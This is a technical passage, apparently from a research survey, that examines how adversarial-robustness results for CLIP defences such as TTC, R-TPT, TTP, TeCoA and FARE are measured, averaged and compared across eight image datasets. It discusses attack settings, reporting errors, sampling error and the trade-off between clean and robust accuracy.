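Step size determines how much of the budget an attack can use. In n steps of size α, an attack can move a pixel value by at most n · α. Liu and colleagues set α to a quarter of ε, so ten steps can cover two and a half times the budget. If α stayed at 1/255 and the attack started from the original image, ten steps could move a value by at most 10/255, and a test labelled 32/255 would really be a test at 10/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues give the budgets and the number of steps for PGD but no step size, so readers can't check whether the attack could use the full budget.

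The choice of attack loss had a small effect on TTC's robust accuracy. The supplement to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports 39.2% under PGD and 38.2% under C&W across sixteen datasets, with perturbations of 1/255. Croce and Hein showed with the DLR loss that this choice can matter far more for other models.

Restarts can only lower the score, provided that the worst result for each image counts. Repeating the defence also matters when it involves randomness. The supplement lists three runs of TTE, which averages predictions over altered copies. On STL10 at 4/255, its accuracy was 32.6% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so a single run could have given a very different result. TTC varied by only 0.3 points on the same dataset.

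### A defence's own settings

Scores sometimes disagree even when the attack settings are the same. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested TTC with ViT-B/32, PGD-100 and a budget of 4/255. On Caltech101, Li and colleagues measured 22.7% and Liu and colleagues measured 47.6%. Their averages over the eight-dataset suite were 6.9% and 26.8%, respectively.

The likely cause is the number of steps in TTC's counterattack, which its developers set to two for attacks at 1/255 and five for attacks at 4/255. The longer counterattack damages more clean images, so TTC's clean accuracy on Pets drops from 83.4% with two steps to 64.7% with five.

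| Tested by | Attack steps | TTC on clean Pets | TTC on attacked Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, five-step TTC | 10 | 64.7 | 36.7 |
| Malik, Aremu and colleagues | 10 | 65.5 | 37.7 |
| Malik, Aremu and colleagues | 100 | 65.5 | 45.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 100 | 61.0 | 47.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | 83.5 | 22.7 |

Li and colleagues' clean scores for TTC are within 0.4 points of the two-step version's on all seven datasets shared by their paper and the supplement. They probably used the two-step setting, which is meant for perturbations of 1/255, against perturbations of 4/255. The other rows look like the five-step version, and the difference between ten and 100 attack steps explains most of the remaining variation among them. This is an inference, because the captions and test images also differ. Running both versions of TTC on the same attacked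 images would settle it.

Neither setting is obviously fair, because using two steps at 4/255 handicaps TTC, while switching to five at that budget assumes that the defender knows how strong the attack will be. Malik, Aremu and colleagues appear to have used five steps at every budget, which is closer to what someone deploying the model could do.

TTC's detection threshold has a similar effect. With two counterattack steps at 1/255, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy from 39.2% to 44.5% and cut clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%. Liu and colleagues also adjusted their own defence, DBD, to the attack, doubling its longer step from α = 2.5 to α = 5 for the one-step attack. A deployed system would have to use one value for every input.

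The size of a counterattack is also a setting of this kind. TTC may change each value by up to 4/255, although a defender's changes don't need to be invisible. This limit restricts what TTC can repair. Even if TTC used its whole budget to reverse an 8/255 perturbation, changes of up to 4/255 would remain, which is enough to break plain CLIP.

### What to state about an attack

Liu and colleagues come closest to a full description. They name the attack library, the loss, the step size and the settings of each part of AutoAttack, and they mention that they did not average gradients over random draws. Someone trying to reproduce a robust score would need all of the following:

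- The norm and every budget tested, with results at several budgets, including 1/255.
- The point at which the budget applies. CLIP's preprocessing divides brightness values by about 0.27, so a limit of 4/255 imposed after that division allows only about one level of real change. The order of resizing and attacking matters for small images, as does rounding to whole levels.
- The system that supplied the gradients, and whether the attack covered all images or only those classified correctly at first.
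- The number of steps, the step size, the starting point, the number of restarts, the loss and the source of the labels.
- Every setting of the defence, with a note of any that changed with the budget or the attack.
- The number of runs and the spread between them, if the attack or the defence makes random choices.

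## What an average over datasets hides

A defence tested on the eight-dataset suite gets sixteen scores, one for clean accuracy and one for robust accuracy on each dataset. Papers usually report all sixteen but base their conclusions on the clean and robust averages, and some average those two into a single number. Either kind of averaging can hide a change that would matter a great deal to someone who works with only one kind of image.

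### Gains and losses that cancel

Two test-time defences barely change CLIP's average accuracy on clean images, but the results on individual datasets are quite different. Li and colleagues report that TTC, which perturbs the image to counter an attack, lowers ViT-B/32's average by 0.7 points. R-TPT, which averages predictions over altered copies of the image, lowers ViT-B/16's by 0.3 points.

| Dataset | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | With TTC | Change | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | With R-TPT | Change |
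|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 91.4 | 86.5 | −4.9 | 94.0 | 93.7 | −0.3 |
| Pets | 85.1 | 83.5 | −1.6 | 88.3 | 87.2 | −1.1 |
| Cars | 60.1 | 48.1 | −12.0 | 65.5 | 67.0 | +1.5 |
| Flowers | 64.0 | 64.3 | +0.3 | 67.4 | 68.7 | +1.3 |
| Aircraft | 18.1 | 18.2 | +0.1 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 |
| DTD | 43.0 | 37.3 | −5.7 | 44.4 | 46.4 | +2.0 |
| EuroSAT | 35.8 | 53.0 | +17.2 | 42.2 | 34.7 | −7.5 |
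| UCF101 | 61.6 | 62.6 | +1.0 | 65.2 | 67.2 | +2.0 |
| Average | 57.4 | 56.7 | −0.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 | −0.3 |

With TTC, CLIP loses a fifth of its correct answers on Cars, but a large gain on EuroSAT offsets most of the loss in the average. Over the other seven datasets, the average loss is 3.3 points. The EuroSAT gain is also weak evidence for TTC, because plain CLIP reached 50.8% on EuroSAT with better captions alone when Liu and colleagues tested it.

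EuroSAT has the opposite effect on R-TPT's average. Over the other seven datasets, R-TPT raises clean accuracy by 0.8 points, so it might be worth using on ordinary photographs even without any risk of attack. On EuroSAT's land-use images, however, it loses nearly 18% of CLIP's correct answers.

Malik, Naseer and Khan report a similar case on a stronger model, the ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. When they added a gated counterattack to R-TPT, 85% of the loss in average clean accuracy came from EuroSAT, where accuracy fell from 55.0% to 43.7%. No other dataset lost more than 1.1 points.

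The plain average also gives every dataset the same weight, although EuroSAT has 8,100 test images and DTD has 1,692. Pooling all the images would give Cars and EuroSAT a combined 48% of the weight. TTC's loss on ViT-B/32 would then become a gain of 0.6 points, and R-TPT's loss on ViT-B/16 would grow to 1.2 points. Neither weighting is obviously right, since the size of a test set mostly reflects how many images its creators collected and how they split them. But a result that changes sign with the weighting is weak evidence that a defence preserves clean accuracy.

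### How undefended CLIP came to average 3%

In the original R-TPT tables, Sheng and colleagues mistakenly report the clean scores for Aircraft as the robust scores. This error alone gives plain ViT-B/16 an average robust accuracy of 3.0%, although it scores 0.0% on the other seven datasets.

A revision dated 27 August 2025 corrected this. The comment on it is "Corrected the results on the Aircraft dataset", with no cause given. The supplement published by the CVPR conference has the uncorrected figures, with R-TPT on ViT-B/32 at 19.1% on Aircraft both before and after the attack, so readers can find two sets of averages for the same experiments.

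The later tables of Li and colleagues keep the scores on the other seven datasets and change Aircraft.

| Backbone and system | Aircraft, original | Aircraft, later | Robust average, original | Robust average, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, plain CLIP | 23.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, MTA | 25.0 | 4.3 | 30.0 | 27.4 |
| ViT-B/16, R-TPT | 23.9 | 13.2 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L/14, MTA | 32.7 | 8.0 | 43.0 | 39.9 |
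| ViT-L/14, R-TPT | 31.7 | 17.2 | 51.4 | 49.6 |

A separate run by Liu and colleagues gave R-TPT 14.4% on Aircraft with ViT-B/16, close to the later figure.

The error raised each average by one eighth of the gap between clean and robust accuracy on Aircraft, so it helped the weakest systems most. R-TPT's lead over MTA on ViT-B/16 was 11.2 points in the original tables and is 12.5 in the later ones. The error therefore made R-TPT's advantage over its rivals look slightly smaller, even though it inflated R-TPT's own score.

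### Averaging clean and robust accuracy together

Malik, Naseer and Khan rank defences by the average of clean accuracy and robustness, (Acc + Rob)/2, and used the same measure to choose the threshold for their drift gate. Liu and colleagues likewise report that DBD achieves its best average over clean and attacked images at a threshold of 0.8.

Li and colleagues tuned AGC on this average using only Caltech101, Pets and UCF101. With the resulting settings, AGC changed ViT-B/16's clean accuracy on those datasets by +0.4, −1.3 and 0.0 points, respectively. On EuroSAT, which they did not use for tuning, AGC lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points.

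Systems with very different uses can have the same combined score. These two both come from the tests on the DataComp model:

| Defence | Acc. | Rob. | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging over altered copies | 74.4 | 55.1 | 64.7 |
| AOM with uniform noise, step 1.4 | 55.2 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

Plain averaging would suit a photo library that almost nobody attacks. AOM, which pushes the image's embedding past the average of its noisy copies, would suit a filter that people constantly try to evade if its robust score were accurate. That score is probably too high, because an attacker could hold AOM to its clean accuracy of 55.2% by leaving the images unchanged. Capping robust accuracy at clean accuracy lowers AOM's combined score to 55.2.

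A combined score above the system's clean accuracy is a warning sign. Label leakage causes this for AGC on ViT-B/32, which has a combined score of 69.8 and a clean accuracy of 56.7%.

**Expected accuracy.** If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, and pick them without regard to what they show, the system's overall accuracy should be

E(q) = (1 − q) · Acc + q · Rob

The combined score is E(½), the accuracy of a service where half the inputs are attacks. Few services can be attacked that often, but equal weights can still be reasonable if an error under attack does more harm than an ordinary error. If it does k times as much harm and a fraction q of inputs are attacks, the weight on robust accuracy becomes qk/(1 − q + qk). That weight is one half when 1% of inputs are attacks and k is 99.

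If a fraction q of images are attacked and all errors are equally harmful, one point of clean accuracy is worth (1 − q)/q points of robust accuracy. That is 1 point at q = 50% and 99 points at q = 1%. So a gate threshold tuned on the combined score will usually interfere with too many clean images for a service that is rarely attacked.

A defence that loses some clean accuracy and gains some robust accuracy breaks even at

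q\* = (clean points lost) / (clean points lost + robust points gained)

| Change to the system | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT added to plain ViT-B/16, eight datasets | 0.3 | 39.9 | 0.7% |
| The same, EuroSAT only | 7.5 | 8.5 | 47% |
| Gated counterattack added to R-TPT, eight datasets | 1.7 | 10.3 | 14% |
| The same, EuroSAT only | 11.2 | 19.2 | 37% |

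The gated counterattack raises R-TPT's combined score from 68.8 to 73.2, but it lowers expected accuracy when fewer than about one image in seven is attacked. For satellite images, R-TPT itself is worth running only if nearly half of them are attacked. These thresholds assume that the attacker targets plain CLIP. An attacker who adapts to the defence would reduce the gain in robust accuracy and raise the thresholds.

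The combined score also halves any change in robust accuracy. Malik, Naseer and Khan reported only the combined score for each of the four attacks they tried. For R-TPT with the gated counterattack, that score falls from 73.2 under ordinary PGD to 70.6 under a version of PGD that averages gradients over random draws. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so robust accuracy must be about five points lower under the second attack.

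### Other ways to summarise the same scores

The next table gives the clean and robust accuracy that Li and colleagues report for five defences on ViT-B/16 at 4/255. "Averaging" means averaging predictions over copies of the image with random changes of perspective. TTP, an earlier method from the same group, adds a border to each image and adapts only those whose embedding shifts a lot, which it treats as a sign of attack. The table omits AGC because its robust scores are inflated. TTC's scores may be too low, since the group seems to have run it at its weaker setting.

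| Dataset | TTC | Averaging | MTA | R-TPT | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 87.6 / 8.4 | 94.2 / 84.4 | 94.3 / 72.1 | 93.7 / 82.0 | 93.5 / 82.3 |
| Pets | 82.3 / 10.4 | 85.0 / 65.9 | 88.0 / 51.8 | 87.2 / 60.2 | 88.3 / 64.7 |
| Cars | 55.0 / 2.9 | 66.0 / 41.8 | 67.7 / 18.5 | 67.0 / 34.7 | 65.4 / 37.4 |
| Flowers | 69.0 / 7.4 | 67.2 / 46.9 | 67.4 / 27.9 | 68.7 / 44.6 | 67.3 / 47.2 |
| Aircraft | 23.3 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 12.7 | 25.0 / 4.3 | 23.9 / 13.2 | 23.9 / 14.8 |
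| DTD | 41.0 / 4.5 | 41.7 / 31.9 | 46.5 / 16.2 | 46.4 / 32.8 | 44.1 / 36.0 |
| EuroSAT | 47.4 / 0.4 | 32.7 / 14.8 | 42.5 / 1.2 | 34.7 / 8.5 | 42.0 / 14.5 |
| UCF101 | 65.8 / 1.6 | 63.9 / 43.4 | 67.5 / 27.5 | 67.2 / 43.2 | 65.0 / 47.2 |
| Average | 58.9 / 4.5 | 59.3 / 42.7 | 62.4 / 27.4 | 61.1 / 39.9 | 61.2 / 43.0 |

Seven summaries calculated from these scores:

| Summary | TTC | Averaging | MTA | R-TPT | TTP |
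|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined average | 31.7 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Largest clean loss on one dataset | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest robust score | 0.4 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept under attack | 8% | 72% | 44% | 65% | 70% |
| Harmonic mean of the two averages | 8.4 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Robust average, corrected for chance | 2.0 | 40.9 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 41.2 |
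| Mean rank on robust accuracy | 5.0 | 1.75 | 4.0 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

TTP comes first on five of the seven, MTA has the smallest clean loss, and averaging keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy.

Listing each defence's change from plain CLIP on every dataset gives the most detail, but it takes eight numbers per defence. The largest loss on any one dataset is a good short substitute. It distinguishes TTP from R-TPT, whose clean averages differ by only 0.1 points. However, it leaves out gains and smaller losses, so it doesn't show that R-TPT improves on plain CLIP on four datasets. It also depends on plain CLIP's captions, which set the baseline.

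Each method's lowest robust score here comes from EuroSAT or Aircraft. R-TPT could lose 70 points on Caltech101 without changing its minimum in the table. A low minimum may also reflect a hard dataset rather than a failed defence. Averaging scores lowest on Aircraft, for example, where plain CLIP classifies only 23.9% of clean images correctly.

**Share of clean accuracy kept.** Dividing robust by clean accuracy rewards systems for being bad at clean images. On ResNet-50 at 1/255, Li and colleagues list a TeCoA-trained model at 37.1% clean and 37.0% robust, so it keeps over 99% of its accuracy. R-TPT keeps 84%, but with 53.7% and 45.2% it is well ahead on both counts. (The attack images for TeCoA evidently came from plain CLIP, which flatters it further.)

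The harmonic mean of clean accuracy (Acc) and robust accuracy (Rob) is 2 · Acc · Rob / (Acc + Rob). It is zero when either accuracy is zero, so plain CLIP scores 0 instead of the 30.7 it gets from the combined average. The drawback is that the relative weights of the two accuracies change from system to system. Differentiating the formula shows that a small gain in robust accuracy raises the harmonic mean (Acc/Rob)² times as much as the same gain in clean accuracy. That ratio is about 2 for TTP and about 170 for TTC. No single attack rate produces weights that vary between systems, so the harmonic mean can't be read as the accuracy anyone would experience.

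Correcting a score for chance gives (score − c)/(1 − c), where c is the accuracy of random guessing. The result is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect system. The correction lowers each robust average here by about two points and doesn't change the ranking. It is more useful on single datasets. R-TPT's 8.5% on EuroSAT becomes −1.7%, which shows that it does worse than guessing. But the corrected score no longer shows how many images the system gets right.

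Ranking the defences on each dataset stops the easy datasets from dominating, but it ignores how large the differences are. Averaging's 0.3-point lead over TTP on EuroSAT counts as much as TTP's 4.1-point lead on DTD.

A method's mean rank also depends on which other methods are compared. TTP and averaging each beat the other on four of the eight datasets, so without R-TPT both would have a mean rank of 1.5. TTP leads only because R-TPT beats averaging on Aircraft and DTD. Zhang and Hardt (2024) analyse this problem in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. They connect it to Arrow's theorem, a result about elections which implies that no reasonable way of combining rankings avoids this problem entirely.

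Plotting each defence's average robust accuracy (vertical axis) against its average clean accuracy shows that every defence except MTA and TTP is beaten on both by another defence. MTA has the higher expected accuracy when attackers alter fewer than about 7% of inputs, and TTP when they alter more. For an attack rate q, defences with equal expected accuracy lie on a line of slope −(1 − q)/q, so readers can use the plot to compare defences at their own attack rate.

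A plot of averages still hides differences between datasets. R-TPT is eliminated because its clean average is 0.1 points below TTP's, yet it has higher clean accuracy than TTP on five datasets. Its lower average comes mostly from EuroSAT, where it scores 34.7% against TTP's 42.0%. Eight small plots, one per dataset, would show this, but readers would no longer get a single answer.

### Sampling error

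Some differences between scores are too small to mean anything. If a system would get a share p of all such images right, and the test set is a random draw of n of them, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. DTD has the smallest test set in the suite, and Caltech101 has the highest scores.

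| Score on ViT-B/16 | Test images | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, plain CLIP, clean | 1,692 | 44.4 | 1.2 | ±2.4 |
| DTD, R-TPT, attacked | 1,692 | 32.8 | 1.1 | ±2.2 |
| Caltech101, plain CLIP, clean | 2,465 | 94.0 | 0.5 | ±0.9 |
| Caltech101, R-TPT, attacked | 2,465 | 82.0 | 0.8 | ±1.5 |

The average over eight datasets is steadier. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the datasets' squared standard errors, divided by eight. This gives a margin of about ±0.5 points for both plain CLIP's average clean accuracy and R-TPT's average robust accuracy.

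These margins are too wide for comparing two systems on the same n images. Both systems get most of the easy images right and most of the hard ones wrong, and images that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which system is better. A paired comparison uses only the images that exactly one system gets right. If the first system alone gets b images right and the second alone gets d right, the difference in accuracy is (b − d)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + d)/n when the difference is small.

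On DTD, R-TPT's clean accuracy is 2.0 points above plain CLIP's, a net gain of 34 images. If the two accuracies are treated as independent measurements, the difference has a margin of ±3.4 points and could easily be chance. If the systems are instead compared image by image, and exactly one of them is right on 169 images, a tenth of the test set, the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points and the gain is probably real. With more than about 300 such images, the gain would be doubtful again.

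On Caltech101, R-TPT's loss of 0.3 points comes to about seven images. If it misclassified 14 images that were previously correct and corrected seven that were previously wrong, the difference would be too small to support any conclusion.

Papers report only totals, so readers can't find b and d or do this calculation. They could if papers published each system's answer for every image, and the files would be small. For a defence that makes random choices, researchers would also need several runs, because the paired formula accounts only for chance variation in which images are in the test set.

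The 0.3-point gap between the average robust accuracies of TTP and averaging is a good candidate for such a test. If we treat the two averages as independent, the margin of error on their difference is about ±0.8 points.

### Eight datasets are not a random sample

Sampling error reflects uncertainty about how a system would do on more images like those in the eight datasets, not on other datasets. Researchers chose the eight by taking most of an existing list rather than sampling at random from all image-classification tasks. That list favours public collections with clean labels and familiar subjects. Two of the eight show vehicles, and none shows medical scans or printed documents.

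*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found on several popular benchmarks that choosing different tasks could change which method seemed best. The same is true of the five defences above. TTP has a higher mean robust accuracy than averaging over all eight datasets, but averaging would lead if either DTD or UCF101 were left out. Malik, Aremu and colleagues leave UCF101 out of their own suite. Of the 70 ways to choose four datasets from the eight, TTP leads in 42, averaging leads in 27, and one is a tie. The larger gaps depend much less on the choice of datasets. TTP beats R-TPT under attack on every dataset, so no choice among the eight could reverse that order.

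The spread between datasets gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the average. If the eight datasets were a random sample of tasks, R-TPT's average effect on ViT-B/16's clean accuracy would have a 95% interval from about −2.9 to +2.4 points. For TTC on ViT-B/32, the interval would run from about −7.7 to +6.3 points. Both are far wider than the margins from image sampling, and testing more images from the same eight datasets would hardly narrow them. Even these intervals are too narrow if the tasks people care about differ from those in the suite.

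## Whether robustness must cost clean accuracy

CLIP models fine-tuned to resist attacks usually do worse on clean fine-grained images than the original CLIP, and the size of the loss varies enormously. Sheng and colleagues tested a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with TeCoA at 4/255. It scored 79.3% on clean Caltech101 images, compared with 91.4% for the original CLIP, and 10.2% on clean Cars images, compared with 60.1%. Some theorists hold that some loss is unavoidable, while others hold that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists but current training fails to find it.

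### A dataset on which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial dataset on which no classifier can do well both with and without an attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x₍d+1₎ each come from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

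With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the label 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change each value by 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, barely moves, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

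For an attacker with at least this budget, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data keeps at most 19% under attack.

In the proof, an attacked example with a correct strong feature and reversed weak features looks exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of the attacked data and the second only 5% of the clean data, so each point of clean accuracy gained by labeling the second kind correctly lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

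### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, which introduced the training method TRADES, start from an identity:

1 − Rob(ε) = (1 − Acc) + B(ε)

The boundary term B(ε) is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of an image it labels differently. The identity holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself prove that robustness conflicts with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the two do conflict. They cut a line into intervals of length ε and give neighbouring intervals opposite labels. A perfect classifier has no clean errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a clean error and a robust error of 50% each.

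TRADES trains on a loss with one part for each term:

L(x, y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ), with the maximum over permitted δ

The first part rewards right answers on clean images, and the second penalises predictions that change nearby. Raising β puts more weight on robustness.

The identity also helps interpret published scores. For the TeCoA model above, the robust error of 99.0% on Cars consists of 89.8 points of clean error and only 9.2 points of boundary error. On Caltech101, the robust error of 55.7% consists of 20.7 points of clean error and 35.0 points of boundary error. A better defence against the attack would help on Caltech101, but it could add little on Cars because the model's clean accuracy there is only 10.2%.

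### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*, asked whether real images resemble these constructions. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest pair of training images from different classes. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and 0.094 on SVHN's house numbers, compared with a usual budget of 0.031 for both.

If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some classifier has both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robustness to perturbations of size up to ε. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacked image lies within ε of its original, so by the triangle inequality it is more than ε from every image of any other class, and the classifier still labels it correctly.

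This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues. Their normal distributions overlap everywhere, so any point could belong to either class and the separation is zero. The measurements suggest that photographs are better described as separated. But building the ideal classifier would require knowing every possible image of each class, including ones nobody has taken. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in practice comes from training methods that don't make the classifier smooth enough around each image, or that generalise poorly to new images.

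Their most realistic dataset, Restricted ImageNet, merges ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds, which is the opposite of a fine-grained test. There seems to be no published measurement of the same kind for Pets, Cars or Aircraft. These datasets would probably pass anyway, because the ℓ∞ distance depends on the single value that differs most, so two photographs with different backgrounds are almost always far apart. EuroSAT is the most likely to fail, because a tile of calm water and a tile of dense forest can both be dark and nearly uniform.

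Passing this separation test would show little about how hard the classes are to tell apart, since one bright pixel is enough to separate two images. A better argument that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy is that fine-grained classes often differ by a lot. A Boeing 737-800 is about six metres longer than a 737-700, and changing each pixel value by four levels cannot hide that. An expert who can tell the two apart in a clean photograph should also be able to do so in an attacked one, so robustness and clean accuracy are unlikely to conflict inherently for that pair.

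### Three ways to fine-tune on attacked images

The main methods for CLIP differ in what they ask of the model once the attacker has altered a training image. Write f for the image encoder in training and f₀ for the original one. TeCoA, from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023), uses labelled images and minimises

max −log p(y | x + δ)

where p compares the image only with captions for the training classes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that nothing in this loss protects captions for other classes, so training can distort the embeddings that those captions need.

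Their own method, FARE, ties the attacked image's embedding to the clean image's original one, without using captions. It minimises

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖²

They prove that the cosine between an image and any caption then changes by at most twice the distance the embedding moves, divided by the embedding's length. This bound covers captions that weren't used in training, but it is loose. If one caption leads another by 0.055, which corresponds to about 99% confidence between the two, it is guaranteed to stay ahead only if the embedding moves by less than about 1.4% of its length.

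Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's loss and add two terms. Their method, PMG-AFT, minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p₀(x + δ) ) + KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

The second term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original CLIP on the same attacked image. The third, which is related to the TRADES penalty, keeps them close to the model's own predictions on the clean image.

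Malik, Aremu and colleagues tested all three with ViT-B/32. The models appear to have been fine-tuned at 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 1/255.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 85.7 / 14.7 | 71.8 / 55.5 | 75.5 / 61.1 | 80.9 / 50.7 |
| Pets | 87.4 / 1.0 | 62.1 / 38.4 | 65.9 / 41.3 | 79.4 / 31.2 |
| Cars | 52.1 / 0.0 | 21.0 / 8.8 | 25.5 / 11.7 | 38.6 / 6.8 |
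| Flowers | 65.4 / 1.1 | 36.8 / 2.5 | 37.1 / 23.5 | 48.0 / 17.2 |
| Aircraft | 20.1 / 0.0 | 5.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.2 | 10.8 / 1.4 |
| DTD | 40.6 / 2.9 | 25.0 / 17.5 | 21.8 / 15.1 | 32.0 / 15.7 |
| EuroSAT | 42.6 / 0.0 | 16.5 / 12.0 | 18.4 / 12.6 | 21.8 / 10.7 |
| Average of twelve | 66.5 / 3.4 | 43.2 / 26.4 | 45.7 / 30.7 | 54.4 / 22.8 |

TeCoA keeps 84% of plain CLIP's clean accuracy on Caltech101, 40% on Cars and 27% on Aircraft. FARE keeps more on every dataset, but its average robust accuracy is lower. TeCoA's robust score on Flowers is identical to its score on Aircraft, probably because of a copying error. A Flowers score near PMG-AFT's would raise TeCoA's robust average to about 28%.

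### How much of the loss buys robustness

If two models are equally robust and one is more accurate on clean images, the other lost more clean accuracy than its robustness required. Schlarmann and colleagues trained a nearly ideal pair for this comparison. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with TeCoA and with FARE, both for two epochs with ten attack steps and a budget of 1/255. The table also includes the original TeCoA model, which was trained for ten epochs with two attack steps. Robust accuracy is measured at 1/255.

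| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 62.2 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 0.3 |
| TeCoA, original | 54.6 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 38.2 |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 38.2 |
| FARE | 62.1 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 38.0 |

On the 13 other datasets, the retrained TeCoA model loses 11.0 points of clean accuracy and FARE loses 3.6, but the two are almost equally robust at 1/255. About two thirds of TeCoA's loss therefore comes with almost no added robustness at that perturbation budget. TeCoA is more robust at larger budgets, with 9.6% accuracy at 4/255 compared with 2.9% for FARE.

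On ImageNet, the retrained TeCoA model gained 8.1 points of clean accuracy while becoming robust. TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels, and ordinary fine-tuning with the same labels would probably have gained more, so this isn't evidence that robustness has no effect on clean accuracy. It does show that the model's loss of clean accuracy on other datasets isn't a general loss of ability to recognise things.

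Schlarmann and colleagues trained the larger ViT-L/14 models on ImageNet with each method at two perturbation budgets and changed nothing else, so comparing these models further separates the effect of the method from that of the budget. All the figures are clean accuracy except those in the last row.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
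| ImageNet | 74.9 | 80.2 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| Caltech101 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| Pets | 93.2 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 91.1 | 87.1 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 37.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 70.6 | 58.1 |
| Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 |
| DTD | 55.2 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 43.8 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 18.3 |
| Average of 13 (without ImageNet) | 73.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
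| Robust average at 4/255 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 20.5 | 32.4 |

Doubling the perturbation budget used in training lowers clean accuracy by about six points for both methods on the 13 datasets, and by 5.0 points for TeCoA on ImageNet. Narrow data and forgotten captions can't easily explain the ImageNet drop, because TeCoA trains on ImageNet's own images and captions. That drop is the best candidate here for a loss caused by robustness itself, at least for a network of this size after two epochs. Longer training might shrink it.

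### Narrow training data

ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds but only a handful of broad car types and a single class for all airliners. Accuracy falls more on datasets whose subjects ImageNet divides less finely. After training at 2/255, TeCoA keeps 86% of plain CLIP's accuracy on Pets, 64% on Cars and 44% on Aircraft.

EuroSAT is a clearer case because FARE does no better than TeCoA on it. FARE's loss keeps embeddings close to their original values only for its training images, which come from ImageNet, and ImageNet has almost nothing like a satellite tile. At 2/255, FARE lost 37 points of clean accuracy on EuroSAT and only two on Pets.

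In the most direct control, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on *clean* images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images only 64 pixels wide. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Fine-tuned on clean images | TeCoA, 1/255 | PMG-AFT, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.9 | 75.0 | 70.3 | 84.8 |
| Cars | 55.3 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 48.2 |
| Flowers | 48.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 | 43.0 |
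| DTD | 41.8 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| EuroSAT | 50.8 | 38.6 | 18.9 | 35.3 |
| Average of sixteen | 60.0 | 54.8 | 47.0 | 55.7 |

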